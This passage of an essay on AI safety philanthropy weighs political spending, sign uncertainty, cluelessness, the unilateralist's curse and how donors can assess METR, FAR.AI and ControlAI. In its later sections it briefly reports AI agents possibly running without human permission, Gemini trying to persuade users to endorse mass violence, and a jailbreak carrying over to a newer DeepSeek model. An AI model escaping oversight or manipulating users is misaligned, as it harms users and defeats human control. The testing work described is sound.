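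Public First's winners include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws. Some of its candidates would have won anyway. If the network's money raised each candidate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), it gained 1.7 extra seats at about $37 million each, roughly the size of Coefficient's grant to Redwood. An experienced legislator who drafts a good bill could be worth that much, but an ordinary supporter in a chamber of 435 probably isn't.

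Spending can also divide natural allies. Public First helped Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly defeat a progressive challenger in North Carolina. A commenter on a Transformer article accused it of alienating the left in such primaries, and of backing Trump supporters with no real commitment to AI safety against more moderate Republicans. Any network that seeks allies in both parties will attract this complaint, but donors can check what a candidate said about AI before receiving the money.

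### The attacks on the movement's funding

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win rules that would favour it over start-ups. By 2026 he was calling groups linked to effective altruism a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The attacks grew in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that official Defense Department accounts published the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that a White House memo called the movement globalist and sectarian. Activists began to map who funded whom.

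The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged that effective altruists had planned the public reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It traced METR, Redwood and the non-profits behind the employees' open letter to the same few funders. It also listed old forum accounts, former housemates and former partners, and noted that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon's own announcement. None of this shows that a donor directed the campaign. The interview shows that Coxon prepared the announcement with a newspaper, as people who resign in protest often do. The rest shows that the field is small, with few donors and many members who know each other.

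The shared funders are still a weakness. The Review presented a technical investigation by METR and Redwood's staff as one step in a political plan. A donor who funds both investigators and election advertisements makes that accusation easier to make, and the investigators may lose credibility with Republicans even if they had no part in the advertising. This harm from political donations doesn't appear in the accounts of the group that receives them.

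Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile account, blames the backlash on the slowdown campaign. That can be only part of the explanation, because Sacks was attacking Anthropic in May 2025, before Public First existed. The campaign probably intensified existing hostility. This hostility did not prevent all cooperation, since six companies signed the White House's accord on safety controls in the same month as the worst attacks.

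The movement has mostly responded by explaining itself. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, called the attention a chance to open up and said that global health receives much more of the movement's money than AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. Robinson and Singer answer the charge that the movement is a cult, but not the charge that its donors have too much influence over AI policy. Mowshowitz responds more directly to the accusation that the companies are spreading fear to win favourable rules. He argues that if they were, they would not discourage their own employees from talking about extinction.

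### Anthropic's gifts and the undisclosed donors

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The network had raised a little over $80 million by the end of June, about a quarter of it from Anthropic. After the second gift, Anthropic's share was at most about 40%. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to one of the super PACs, and other Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in a single quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*.

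Newspapers assumed that Anthropic's February gift would pay for election advertisements. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden this. Neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected the press, and Transformer thought the confusion had helped Public First by making it look like a match for Leading the Future. The condition restricts less than it seems to, because if Public First Action would have spent $20 million on public education anyway, Anthropic's gift frees the same amount of other donors' money for elections.

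Some of those other donors are unknown. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that the non-profit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not name. Leading the Future named all the donors to its super PAC, but it also funds a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who openly gave $500,000 to Public First's side, said the arrangement seemed fairly standard. It is in Washington, but it is awkward for a group whose main demand is that AI companies be more transparent. It also means that ordinary donors can't tell how much of the network depends on people with shares in a developer.

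Companies give to groups that already agree with them, so agreement between Anthropic and Public First is not evidence of bias. Anthropic (2026) asks for independent testing, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous releases. ARI criticised the FRONTIER Act for letting developers make the first decision about releasing a risky model. Taking that decision away from developers would restrict Anthropic as well as its rivals, but Anthropic asks for much the same restriction, so the criticism doesn't show that ARI is independent either.

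Bias is easiest to detect where Anthropic's interests conflict with Public First's principles. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. It also relies heavily on unreleased models for its own research, so strict limits on internal use could do it serious harm. It would suggest bias if Public First campaigned hard for export controls but neglected internal use, or if it changed its position soon after a gift. It would also suggest bias if Public First stayed silent about a failure at Anthropic after condemning the same kind of failure at OpenAI.

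A group would give evidence of its independence if it campaigned for a rule that Anthropic opposed, or if it criticised the company publicly and kept the same policy when the next gift was due. One small sign of independence is that Carson's ARI fought the draft that Obernolte had written, even though the Stanford Review lists Anthropic as the top contributor to Obernolte's campaign. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic directs the whole movement, but it is little evidence of what Public First would do if the company threatened to stop giving. A network that gets 40% of its money from one source would have to cut staff or find new donors quickly if it lost that source, and its leaders know this before anyone makes a threat.

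## Giving when the effect might be good or bad

A donor who has weighed the arguments about a campaign or a testing group can still be unsure whether the money would lower the risk of catastrophe or raise it. This is called sign uncertainty, and it differs from the ordinary risk that a project will fail.

Suppose a research project has a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 10 units (each a one-in-a-million change, as before) and otherwise does nothing. Suppose also that a campaign has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by 10 units and a 45% chance of raising it by 10. Each lowers the risk by 1 unit on average, but the campaign can do harm, while the research can at worst waste the money.

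The case for the campaign also depends much more on estimating the odds accurately. If the donor has overestimated both chances of success by 5 percentage points, then on average the research still lowers the risk by half a unit, but the campaign doesn't change it. If the overestimate is 10 points, on average the research doesn't change the risk and the campaign raises it by 1 unit.

### The odds that grantmakers give

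Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board as part of the 2017 grant, thinks the odds that his work on AI does good are barely better than even. 80,000 Hours asked him in the 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* whether a well-defined safety project was about 60% likely to help or only 51%. He said he tended to think it was "worse than 51/49". For example, promising research might draw people away from an approach that would have worked, or a good researcher might annoy the wrong person at the wrong time.

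Karnofsky's 51/49 estimate was about effects on everyone who will ever live, over billions of years. He said that distributing malaria bed nets would also come very close to 50/50 by that standard. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that work on alignment or security might be about 60% likely to look good in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds become more reasonable as the aim gets smaller. Donors who mainly want to prevent a disaster in the next few decades have a smaller aim, and 51/49 was not his estimate for it.

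People who repeat the figure tend to drop this qualification. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that he is making things worse, and puts the longer quotation in a footnote. The same post reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

A grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on AI and other threats to humanity's future, told prospective donors that nobody could honestly say a gift to the fund would definitely do more good than harm. The grantmaker personally doubted that any such project could be more than 60 or 70% likely to improve the long-term future. Each project depends on a long chain of uncertain steps. For example, persuading a senator to back a bill on large models helps only if the bill passes, regulators enforce it and it slows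 the right developers.

None of these figures comes from counting past successes and failures. The grantmaker admitted that the fund had not kept good track of its harmful grants and could not name its ten worst. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* puts the chance that the whole field has done good so far at about 60%, but its author has little confidence in that number.

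A large set of projects is more likely to do good overall than any one of them, because good and bad surprises partly cancel. Suppose a fund makes 100 independent grants, and each does one unit of good or one unit of harm. If each grant is 60% likely to do good, the fund does more good than harm about 97% of the time. If each is only 51% likely to do good, that falls to about 54%, and the fund would need around 10,000 grants to reach 98%. But real grants are not independent, and most of them may fail together if they all rely on the same mistaken theory. A single disastrous grant could also outweigh all the good ones.

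### Going by the expected value

The standard way to decide is to multiply each possible effect by its probability, add up the results, and give if the total is positive. Take recipient B from the first section, and suppose that a gift to B either lowers the risk by 6 units or raises it by 4. If p is the chance that it helps, the expected fall in risk is

6 × p − 4 × (1 − p)

If a gift has a probability p of lowering the risk by 6 units and otherwise raises it by 4, it lowers the risk on average whenever p is above 40%. At 45%, the gift is more likely to do harm than good, but it still lowers the risk by half a unit on average. A gift can also be more likely to do good and still do harm on average, as when it has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 2 units and a 40% chance of raising it by 4. The odds that grantmakers quote therefore aren't enough to decide whether to give, because they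 leave out the size of each effect.

When the possible good and harm are equally large, the expected benefit is that size multiplied by 2p − 1, where p is the probability of good. It is 20% of the full effect at odds of 60/40, 2% at 51/49 and 0.2% at 50.1/49.9. Even after this large reduction, work on AI could do more expected good than work on other causes if the stakes are large enough. Karnofsky thinks it probably does, though uncertainty about whether the effect is good or bad is one reason he doubts that it is better by several orders of magnitude.

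Nobody can tell a 51% chance of doing good from a 50.1% chance, or from a 49.9% chance, at which the gift does harm on average. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) still favours having donors "run the numbers", arguing that people make better decisions with precise estimates, even rough ones. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, so similar guesses about which actions do good should be better than nothing.

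That record supports guesses about the next few years, which can be checked against events. It gives much less support to guesses about the far future, because nobody has ever been able to check one. Expected value is therefore a better guide for a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next twenty years than for one who wants to improve the next billion years.

### When there may be no probability to use

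In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two ways in which people can be clueless about the effects of their actions. In one, the unknown effects are equally likely whichever way a person acts. For example, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children they have. A descendant of one of those children might become a murderous dictator, but there is no reason to think this more likely if the person helps than if they don't. Greaves argues that these possibilities cancel out when calculating the expected effects, so they should not worry anyone.

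In the harder case, which she calls complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect large indirect benefits, specific reasons to expect large indirect harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a donation for bed nets, which saves children's lives and so probably makes the population larger. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad. Many donations to AI safety raise the same problem. Better monitoring may stop a dangerous model, but it may also lead a company to release the next one sooner.

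Greaves explores the idea that a donor in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the evidence on recipient B supports every value of p from 30% to 70%. The expected effect then runs from a rise of 1 unit to a fall of 3, and neither giving nor keeping the money is better across the whole range. She considers three rules for such cases:

- An option is permissible unless another is better at every probability in the range. The donor may then give or not give.
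- An option is permissible only if no other is better at any probability in the range. Both giving and not giving are then wrong.
- When the probabilities disagree, there is no fact about whether an option is permissible.

Greaves finds the last rule the most promising account of why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Under all three rules, the donor should give if new evidence raises the bottom of the range from 30% to 45%, because the expected effect would then be good across the whole range. Research that narrows the range can therefore be worth paying for even when the donor can't yet choose a project.

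She is not sure how serious the problem is. Decisions about careers, children and wars have the same structure, and most people make them without being paralysed. She also accepts that the sceptics may be right that a rational donor should simply settle on a probability and use it. Lewis recounts that another philosopher, Andreas Mogensen, later went further and called settling on a probability a naive response.

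DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, draws a more radical conclusion from three premises:

1. To prefer one action for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
2. Someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such grounds in either direction.
3. Everyone's understanding is that coarse, for any two actions, because people have not thought of some outcomes and can picture others only vaguely.

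If all three are true, concern for everyone's good gives a donor no reason to prefer one gift to another, or to keeping the money. But compassion and honesty can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences, as DiGiovanni points out. For example, a donor could refuse to pay for a misleading advertisement.

One reply is that unknown benefits and unknown harms cancel, as they do in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing which is larger is no reason to treat them as exactly equal. A second reply is that people also lack a full picture of everyday decisions and manage well enough. DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree, since people understand everyday life far better and can learn from repeated success. The third premise is therefore the weakest one for a donor who needs to understand only the next few decades.

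In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a contest for rebuttals, which drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), arguing that even a donor with a range of probabilities can rule out some options. Suppose research is worth +10 and advocacy −10 on one view of AI, the values are reversed on another, and a third project is worth −1 on both. The donor can't say whether research beats advocacy, but choosing between them by coin toss has an expected value of zero on either view, which is better than the third project's −1. One judge replied that this leaves the donor with options that are best on one view and may be terrible on another.

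Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed a score instead of a yes or no. It divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. For recipient B the range runs from −1 to +3, so if keeping the money is worth exactly zero, the score is 0.5 in favour of giving. But if the lowest reasonable value of p were 10% instead of 30%, the range would run from −3 to +3 and the score would be zero. The score therefore depends on where the range ends, and one judge objected that nobody knows where such ranges end.

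Aldred and Tremlett report that the three judges said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. That is weak evidence for the argument, because the judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton.

### Extra weight on avoiding harm

Many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A driver who runs someone over does something worse than a driver who passes an injured stranger without stopping, even if both victims die. A donor who agrees might count each unit of harm as k units. If the possible good and harm are equally large, the gift is then worth making only if its chance of doing good is above k/(k + 1). That threshold is 67% if harm counts double and 75% if it counts triple. If the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaker is right about the odds, the stricter donor would reject every project whose good and bad outcomes are about the same size.

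The distinction applies less clearly to donors, who rarely do the damage themselves. A charity spends the money, a developer reads its research, and the developer's managers decide what to build. People usually put most of the blame on whoever makes the last free choice. But someone who pays for an act shares responsibility if they could foresee its results. Open Philanthropy knew in 2017 that OpenAI could spend the grant on stronger models. Epoch AI's donors had much less reason to expect that three of its researchers would start a company to automate all work. Giving extra weight to harm therefore seems more appropriate for the OpenAI grant than for the gifts to Epoch.

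Taken strictly, the principle would forbid almost everything, because even a trip to the shops changes who is born and so leads to some future crimes. Its defenders can limit it to harm caused in a specific, foreseeable way. A more serious objection is that the people in danger have no reason to care whether a donor caused a catastrophe or failed to prevent one. At even odds, a gift to recipient B lowers their risk by 1 unit on average, but a donor who counts harm double would refuse to make it, protecting their own conscience while leaving everyone else slightly less safe.

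In practice, this position means favouring projects that can't do much damage, such as helping hospitals defend their computers, over projects that could do more good but also more harm.

### Other causes and waiting

Karnofsky suggests global poverty or farm animal welfare, instead of AI safety, for donors who want a smaller but more reliably good effect. Those causes also have the problem of distant effects. Besides the population question, Greaves mentions a worry that foreign-funded clinics weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

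It is inconsistent to reject AI safety because its effects on the far future are unknowable and then choose bed nets without applying the same test to them. The switch makes sense for a donor who ignores effects that nobody can estimate, which philosophers call bracketing. But that donor can also bracket the far future when judging AI safety, and count only the chance of saving people alive today. Bed nets might still be the better choice on those terms, but an AI safety project's odds of doing good would be better than those Karnofsky gave.

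Waiting can help if it brings better evidence. Suppose recipient B is equally likely to do good or harm, and that waiting a year would reveal which. Giving now lowers the risk by 1 unit on average, while waiting and giving only if B will do good lowers it by an average of 3. Waiting is then better unless the delay reduces the gift's effect by more than two-thirds.

Evidence is rarely that clear, and waiting has risks. The money may achieve less once Anthropic's staff start giving, and a catastrophe might come before the donor has learned enough. DiGiovanni doubts that leaving the decision to the future avoids cluelessness, for much the same reasons that apply to acting now. Karnofsky also warns about policies meant to keep options open. Giving a government new powers for later use is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office or how they will use those powers.

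### The unilateralist's curse

Uncertainty about whether an action will do good or harm is more damaging when many people can act alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many others could have released rabbits but had not, and one optimist was enough. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how, when each member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

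Suppose a project's true value is −1, so it does slight harm. Ten donors each estimate its value, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Any one of them can pay for the whole project. Each donor has a 30.9% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.691^10, or about 97.5%

No donor in this example is selfish, careless or biased towards giving. The table compares five ways of deciding, and includes an equally good project worth +1 to show how much good donors forgo by being cautious.

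| How the ten donors decide | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| Each gives if their own estimate is above 0 | 97.5% | almost 100% |
| Each gives only if their own estimate is above 3 | 21% | 82% |
| One donor, chosen in advance, decides | 31% | 69% |
| At least six must favour the project | 5% | 83% |
| They average their estimates and give if the result is above 0 | 6% | 94% |

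Pooling estimates works best here, because it uses everyone's information. Donors who can't talk to each other can still require a higher estimated value before they give. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case in which projects' true values average zero, and both those values and the donors' errors have a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0.54 with two donors and 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* criticises the belief that the unilateralist's curse affects everyone who can act alone, and a donor who has already raised their threshold in this way does largely escape it.

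The 97.5% figure assumes that the donors' errors are independent, that one gift is enough to start the project, and that the effect is the same whoever pays. Donors in AI safety often read the same posts and consult the same few experts. If their errors were identical, ten donors would be no more likely than one to back the harmful project, but averaging their estimates would not help either. Large organisations also need money from more than one source, so the curse applies mostly to small projects.

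More people will have the money to fund a small project as Anthropic's staff become able to give away their shares. With 100 independent donors, at least one would fund even a project worth −3 in 99.9% of cases. Grantmaking funds don't automatically solve this problem. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, evaluators take turns choosing, so one enthusiast may be enough to get a project funded.

Deferring to others has its own dangers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* stresses that history does not clearly favour conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful rebels better than failed ones. They also suggest that a fair vote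 might include the public as well as the people able to act.

If small donors in AI safety all deferred to Coefficient Giving, they would be following the table's third rule, under which nearly a third of harmful projects get money and nearly a third of good ones do not. If all ten donors had to agree instead, the good project worth +1 would go unfunded 97.5% of the time, because one pessimist could block it.

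The reasons other donors turned down a group matter to anyone thinking of funding it. If one donor values a project at +3 and nine others value it at −1 on average, the average of all ten is −0.6, and the first donor should probably not fund it. But if the nine never looked at the project, or liked it but had already spent their budgets, their refusals are no evidence that it would do harm.

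## How a donor can assess a particular organisation

A donor can check for most of these routes to harm by reading an organisation's accounts and policies, and by watching what developers do after it publishes.

| Question | Evidence to look for | How much it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the work, and do reckless developers use it too? | products or procedures that changed soon after a finding | that a developer acted, but not how much safer it became |
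| Does it raise or lower the safety tax? | the time, staff and computing power it needs | the cost in a trial, which may differ from the cost at a large company |
| Could a company sell it? | start-ups with a similar product, or the group's own admissions | that there is demand, but not how much the work speeds up AI |
| Would someone else have paid? | recent grants, reserves and published funding gaps | whether there is a gap now, but not who would have filled it |
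| Where do former staff go? | annual reports and professional profiles | where people went, but not whether they would have gone anyway |
| Who funds it? | tax filings, lists of funders and rules on gifts | direct dependence, but not hopes of future access or jobs |
| Can it publish against a developer's wishes? | contracts, notes on redactions, and reports that embarrassed a company | that it has done so before, but not what it held back |

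Whether reckless developers use an organisation's work matters most when the work slows down those who adopt it, because such work does harm if careful developers lose too much of their lead. A developer's published promise is weak evidence that it uses the work. For example, METR's *Updates* page lists xAI among the companies with a safety policy, but xAI's policy is cursory.

Some organisations admit that their work may help advance AI. Epoch AI's staff say this about many of their projects on the *Support us* page, and mention a mathematics benchmark they created with OpenAI. The admission is believable because it can only put off donors who worry about the speed of AI progress, but those donors can't tell from it by how many weeks the work has sped up that progress.

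Former staff are harder to trace. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, had 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025, and reports that alumni have gone to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute. An annual report will feature the moves that donors like. A job at Google DeepMind could also be in either safety or building stronger models. Donors can ask for a full list of leavers and their jobs.

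### METR, a model tester

METR names many of its funders, including the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute. It takes no money from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. It also refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. METR's founder, Barnes, said in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to such gifts within limits.

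This rule affects whether others would fund METR anyway. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so a gift of $10,000 now would hardly change its plans. But because the rule bars gifts from Anthropic's newly rich staff, in later years METR may need donors without such ties more than other groups do.

METR has some freedom to publish against a developer's wishes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. No company could veto the report, but any could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and each could redact what it had shared. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite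 comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all this itself, which counts in its favour. Still, a donor can't use the report to tell which developer is the most careful, although many of the arguments about harm depend on that. Outsiders also can't assume that the list of funders is complete. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that staff sort facts about funding and relationships with developers into six levels of confidentiality, only some of which are public.

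The most serious worry concerns METR's best-known result, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by the time a person would need, had doubled about every seven months for six years. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by a contributor to METR's tests, argues that the graph of this trend draws money into AI. Partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the graph in January 2026 as the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay compares the trend to Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that became a schedule because each chip maker invested enough to keep up with it.

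A member of METR's staff had answered a similar charge in an online discussion, writing that the graph mainly informed the public, because companies already believed that AI would soon help to improve itself and the public did not. If the graph mainly sped companies up, the staff member argued, they would be asking METR how to make their agents more capable, and their plans would include targets for task length. METR also publishes no leaderboard and keeps many of its tasks private. This is a good answer about developers, who know their own models better than METR does, but a weaker one about investors, who know less and whose money buys the computing power.

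### FAR.AI, a technical research group

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, looks for ways to break AI systems and ways to make them more robust. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters and said it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30.

Leading developers act on some of FAR.AI's findings. One of its tests showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 for related work, so it has a reason to present the result favourably. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical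 Research* reports that OpenAI also made fixes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was evidently less attentive to known faults. In May 2026, FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for an older DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor.

METR doesn't charge companies for its work, while FAR.AI charges them market rates where it can, "to avoid subsidizing private actors", as it explains in *We are committed to transparency*. FAR.AI limits income from developers, and from charities acting for them, to 10% of its revenue. It keeps the right to publish what it learns and has turned down contracts that would have restricted this. But it signs non-disclosure agreements, so it often can't comment on tests of unreleased models.

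One of FAR.AI's funders is the AI Safety Fund. Longterm Wiki lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as the fund's founders. A donor could ask whether FAR.AI counts the fund's grant towards its 10% limit.

FAR.AI's ambitions give donors who worry about spillovers grounds for concern. It hopes its research could prove as transformative as RLHF, which some people in AI safety blame for speeding up the race. In *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, it also promises donors that it publishes all its research and source code, so any developer can use them. Its policy allows it to withhold work that would clearly harm safety, but the example it gives is an unrepaired weakness in a model, and it doesn't mention methods that make models more capable.

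The Gemini case is FAR.AI's best defence against the concern that its work does harm. According to Founders Pledge, Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework covered manipulation, and even Google missed this fault until outsiders found it. The discovery led Google to do more safety work, and teaching a model to refuse such requests does not make it more capable. The case is a stronger defence of FAR.AI's testing than of its robustness research, since a model that fails less often is also easier to sell.

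### ControlAI, a campaign group

ControlAI (2026) wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. By March 2026, its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and more than 110 had done so by then.

These numbers measure reach, and a lawmaker can support a campaign with little effort or risk. Supporters' later actions are better evidence. The campaign led to two debates in the House of Lords, and one supporter proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that describes superintelligent AI as able to escape human oversight.

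A donor would need to adapt the questions about sales and the safety tax for a campaign group such as ControlAI. It has nothing to sell to a developer, and it affects the safety tax only through the laws it persuades governments to pass. A ban in Britain alone would bind Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but would not stop work in the United States or China. ControlAI therefore wants a coalition of countries that would enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions.

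Its published summary of results does not name its funders, whereas PauseAI says it publishes who gave it how much. A donor can then check where those funders get their own money. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a large donor to PauseAI, says in *Finances* that it accepts no money from Big Tech.

ControlAI describes superintelligence as a threat to national security, and this could backfire. A minister who becomes convinced that superintelligence could overturn the balance of power might decide to build it before a rival does. A few ministers who react this way could do enough harm to outweigh the benefit of support from hundreds of backbenchers.

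In ControlAI's defence, governments already hear about AI's power from developers and from their own armed forces. ControlAI also tells lawmakers that nobody could control a very powerful AI, which is a reason not to build one, and it asks for a ban in the same meeting. It says many lawmakers had never heard of this danger before. Donors can test this defence by reading what ControlAI's supporters say in Parliament to see whether they ask for limits on AI or for Britain to take the lead.

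### What a check is worth

Answering these questions takes time, and a rough calculation can show how much is worth spending. As an illustration, suppose a project has a 55% chance of doing 10 units of good, a 30% chance of having no effect and a 15% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.55 × 10 + 0.30 × 0 − 0.15 × 20 = 2.5

A check that always exposed the harmful case in time to stop it would remove the last loss and raise the expected value to 5.5. The donor should therefore be willing to give up as much as 3 units for it. A check that caught half of the harmful cases would be worth 1.5. The last column of the table shows the results if the harmful outcome is twice as bad.

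| | Harm of 20 units | Harm of 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| Give without checking | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Give unless a check that catches half finds harm | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| Give unless a perfect check finds harm | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Value of the check that catches half | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Value of the perfect check | 3 | 5.5 |

If the harm is 40 units, a donor who can't check should keep the money, and keeping it has a value of zero. Each check in that column is therefore worth the full expected value of the gift it makes possible.

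Checks also reject good projects by mistake. In the first column, if the check that catches half of the harmful cases also rejected 20% of the good ones, those rejections would lose 1.1 units and leave the check worth only 0.4. If it rejected more than about 27% of the good ones, the donor would do better without it. A rule against funding anyone who has ever worked for a developer could easily be worse than no check.

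If a project's effects are proportional to the money it receives, the check that catches half is worth buying as long as it costs less than 37.5% of the gift. That limit is $37,500 for a gift of $100,000, but less than $190, or a few hours of the donor's time, for a gift of $500. Mowshowitz similarly advises people who give large sums to do research in proportion to the amount, and people who give small sums not to let the research stop them from giving.

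### How grantmakers limit harm

Professional grantmakers have more time than most donors to assess organisations, but less than their budgets suggest. Twelve recommenders judged applications in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, which was expected to distribute $34.92 million. One of them, Mowshowitz, worked well beyond the required hours and still didn't have time to seriously investigate every promising application. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists the nine recommenders who agreed to be named, so outsiders can look for ties between them and the recipients, but can't do so for the three who stayed anonymous.

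The Long-Term Future Fund has faced similar pressure. In its April 2019 round, the fund's managers combined independent votes with discussion, and the Centre for Effective Altruism then did its own due diligence (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, the fund approved 34 of 211 applications in 2020 and 263 of 878 in the year to March 2023. The share approved rose from 16% to 30%, which could mean better applicants or looser standards. The number of applications also roughly quadrupled, so each got less attention unless the team grew as much.

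**Staged payments** let a donor check a project after it has started. Suppose the donor in the illustration pays half now and half after a perfect review, and that both good and harm grow in proportion to spending. A harmful project then does only 10 units of harm, and the expected value rises from 2.5 to 4. But staged payments don't help if the harm comes all at once, as when a group publishes a discovery that it can't take back.

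At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, trusted individuals can approve an early "speculation grant", which most recipients get within a month, while the full round takes six to eight months. Past recipients must apply again for each new round, usually to different recommenders. New recommenders may notice what earlier ones missed, though they may also know less about the organisation's history.

**Restricted grants** pay for one purpose only. Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI both restricted grants and general support since 2025, but its 2017 grant to OpenAI was all general support. A restriction changes little if the group would have done the work anyway, as with Anthropic's gift to Public First Action. Founders Pledge's $500,000 for FAR.AI's work on manipulation is under 2% of the $30 million FAR.AI had raised, so whether the restriction matters depends on how much FAR.AI had already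 planned to spend on the team doing that work.

**Publication conditions** depend on which harm the funder fears. A funder of model testing might insist on the right to publish results that a developer dislikes, and on a note wherever a company has removed something important. A funder worried about spillovers might instead want limits on publishing some technical work, such as an outside review before the group releases a method that could make models more capable. It makes sense to agree on these conditions before the research starts, when nobody has a discovery they are eager to announce.

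**Reviews after the grant** are the weakest part of the process. Recipients do report on their work, as in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), but they have little reason to look for harm they have done. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmakers admitted that the fund kept no good record of its harmful grants. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* gives a better example of learning from a grant. While working for the Long-Term Future Fund, ARM Fund's team paid for Robert Miles's explainer videos about AI, partly to find out whether such videos could work, and kept funding him after they reached hundreds of thousands of people. To check for harm, a reviewer would also need to find out what those viewers did next, including whether any went to work on making AI more capable.

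All these safeguards have drawbacks. Mowshowitz thinks that frequent applications distract good researchers and push them towards work that looks good to funders, so he favours unconditional grants to people with a strong record. A testing group that needs its next instalment may also become wary of offending its funder, just as other groups are wary of offending developers. Some people in policy think funders already exaggerate the risk of accidental harm, especially from new projects. If they are right, the error would be hard to notice, because a funder can see the damage from a bad grant but rarely the good that a rejected project would have done.

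### What a small donor can do

Someone giving $500 can't ask for a board seat, a private briefing or payment in stages, and most donors of that size can't restrict the gift either. For example, online donations to METR are unrestricted, according to its *Why donate?* page, so a donor who likes METR's investigations but dislikes its graph pays for both.

Small donors have some advantages. They may know a capable person whom no large funder has noticed. Mowshowitz recommends using such knowledge because the obvious opportunities usually have money already, and better-informed people may have turned down the rest. Small donors can also support political groups that many grantmakers can't fund, or fund only rarely. And their money matters more to a group with a small budget. *One year of PauseAI UK* reported that the group had no funding beyond June 2026, at a time when METR was raising tens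 of millions.

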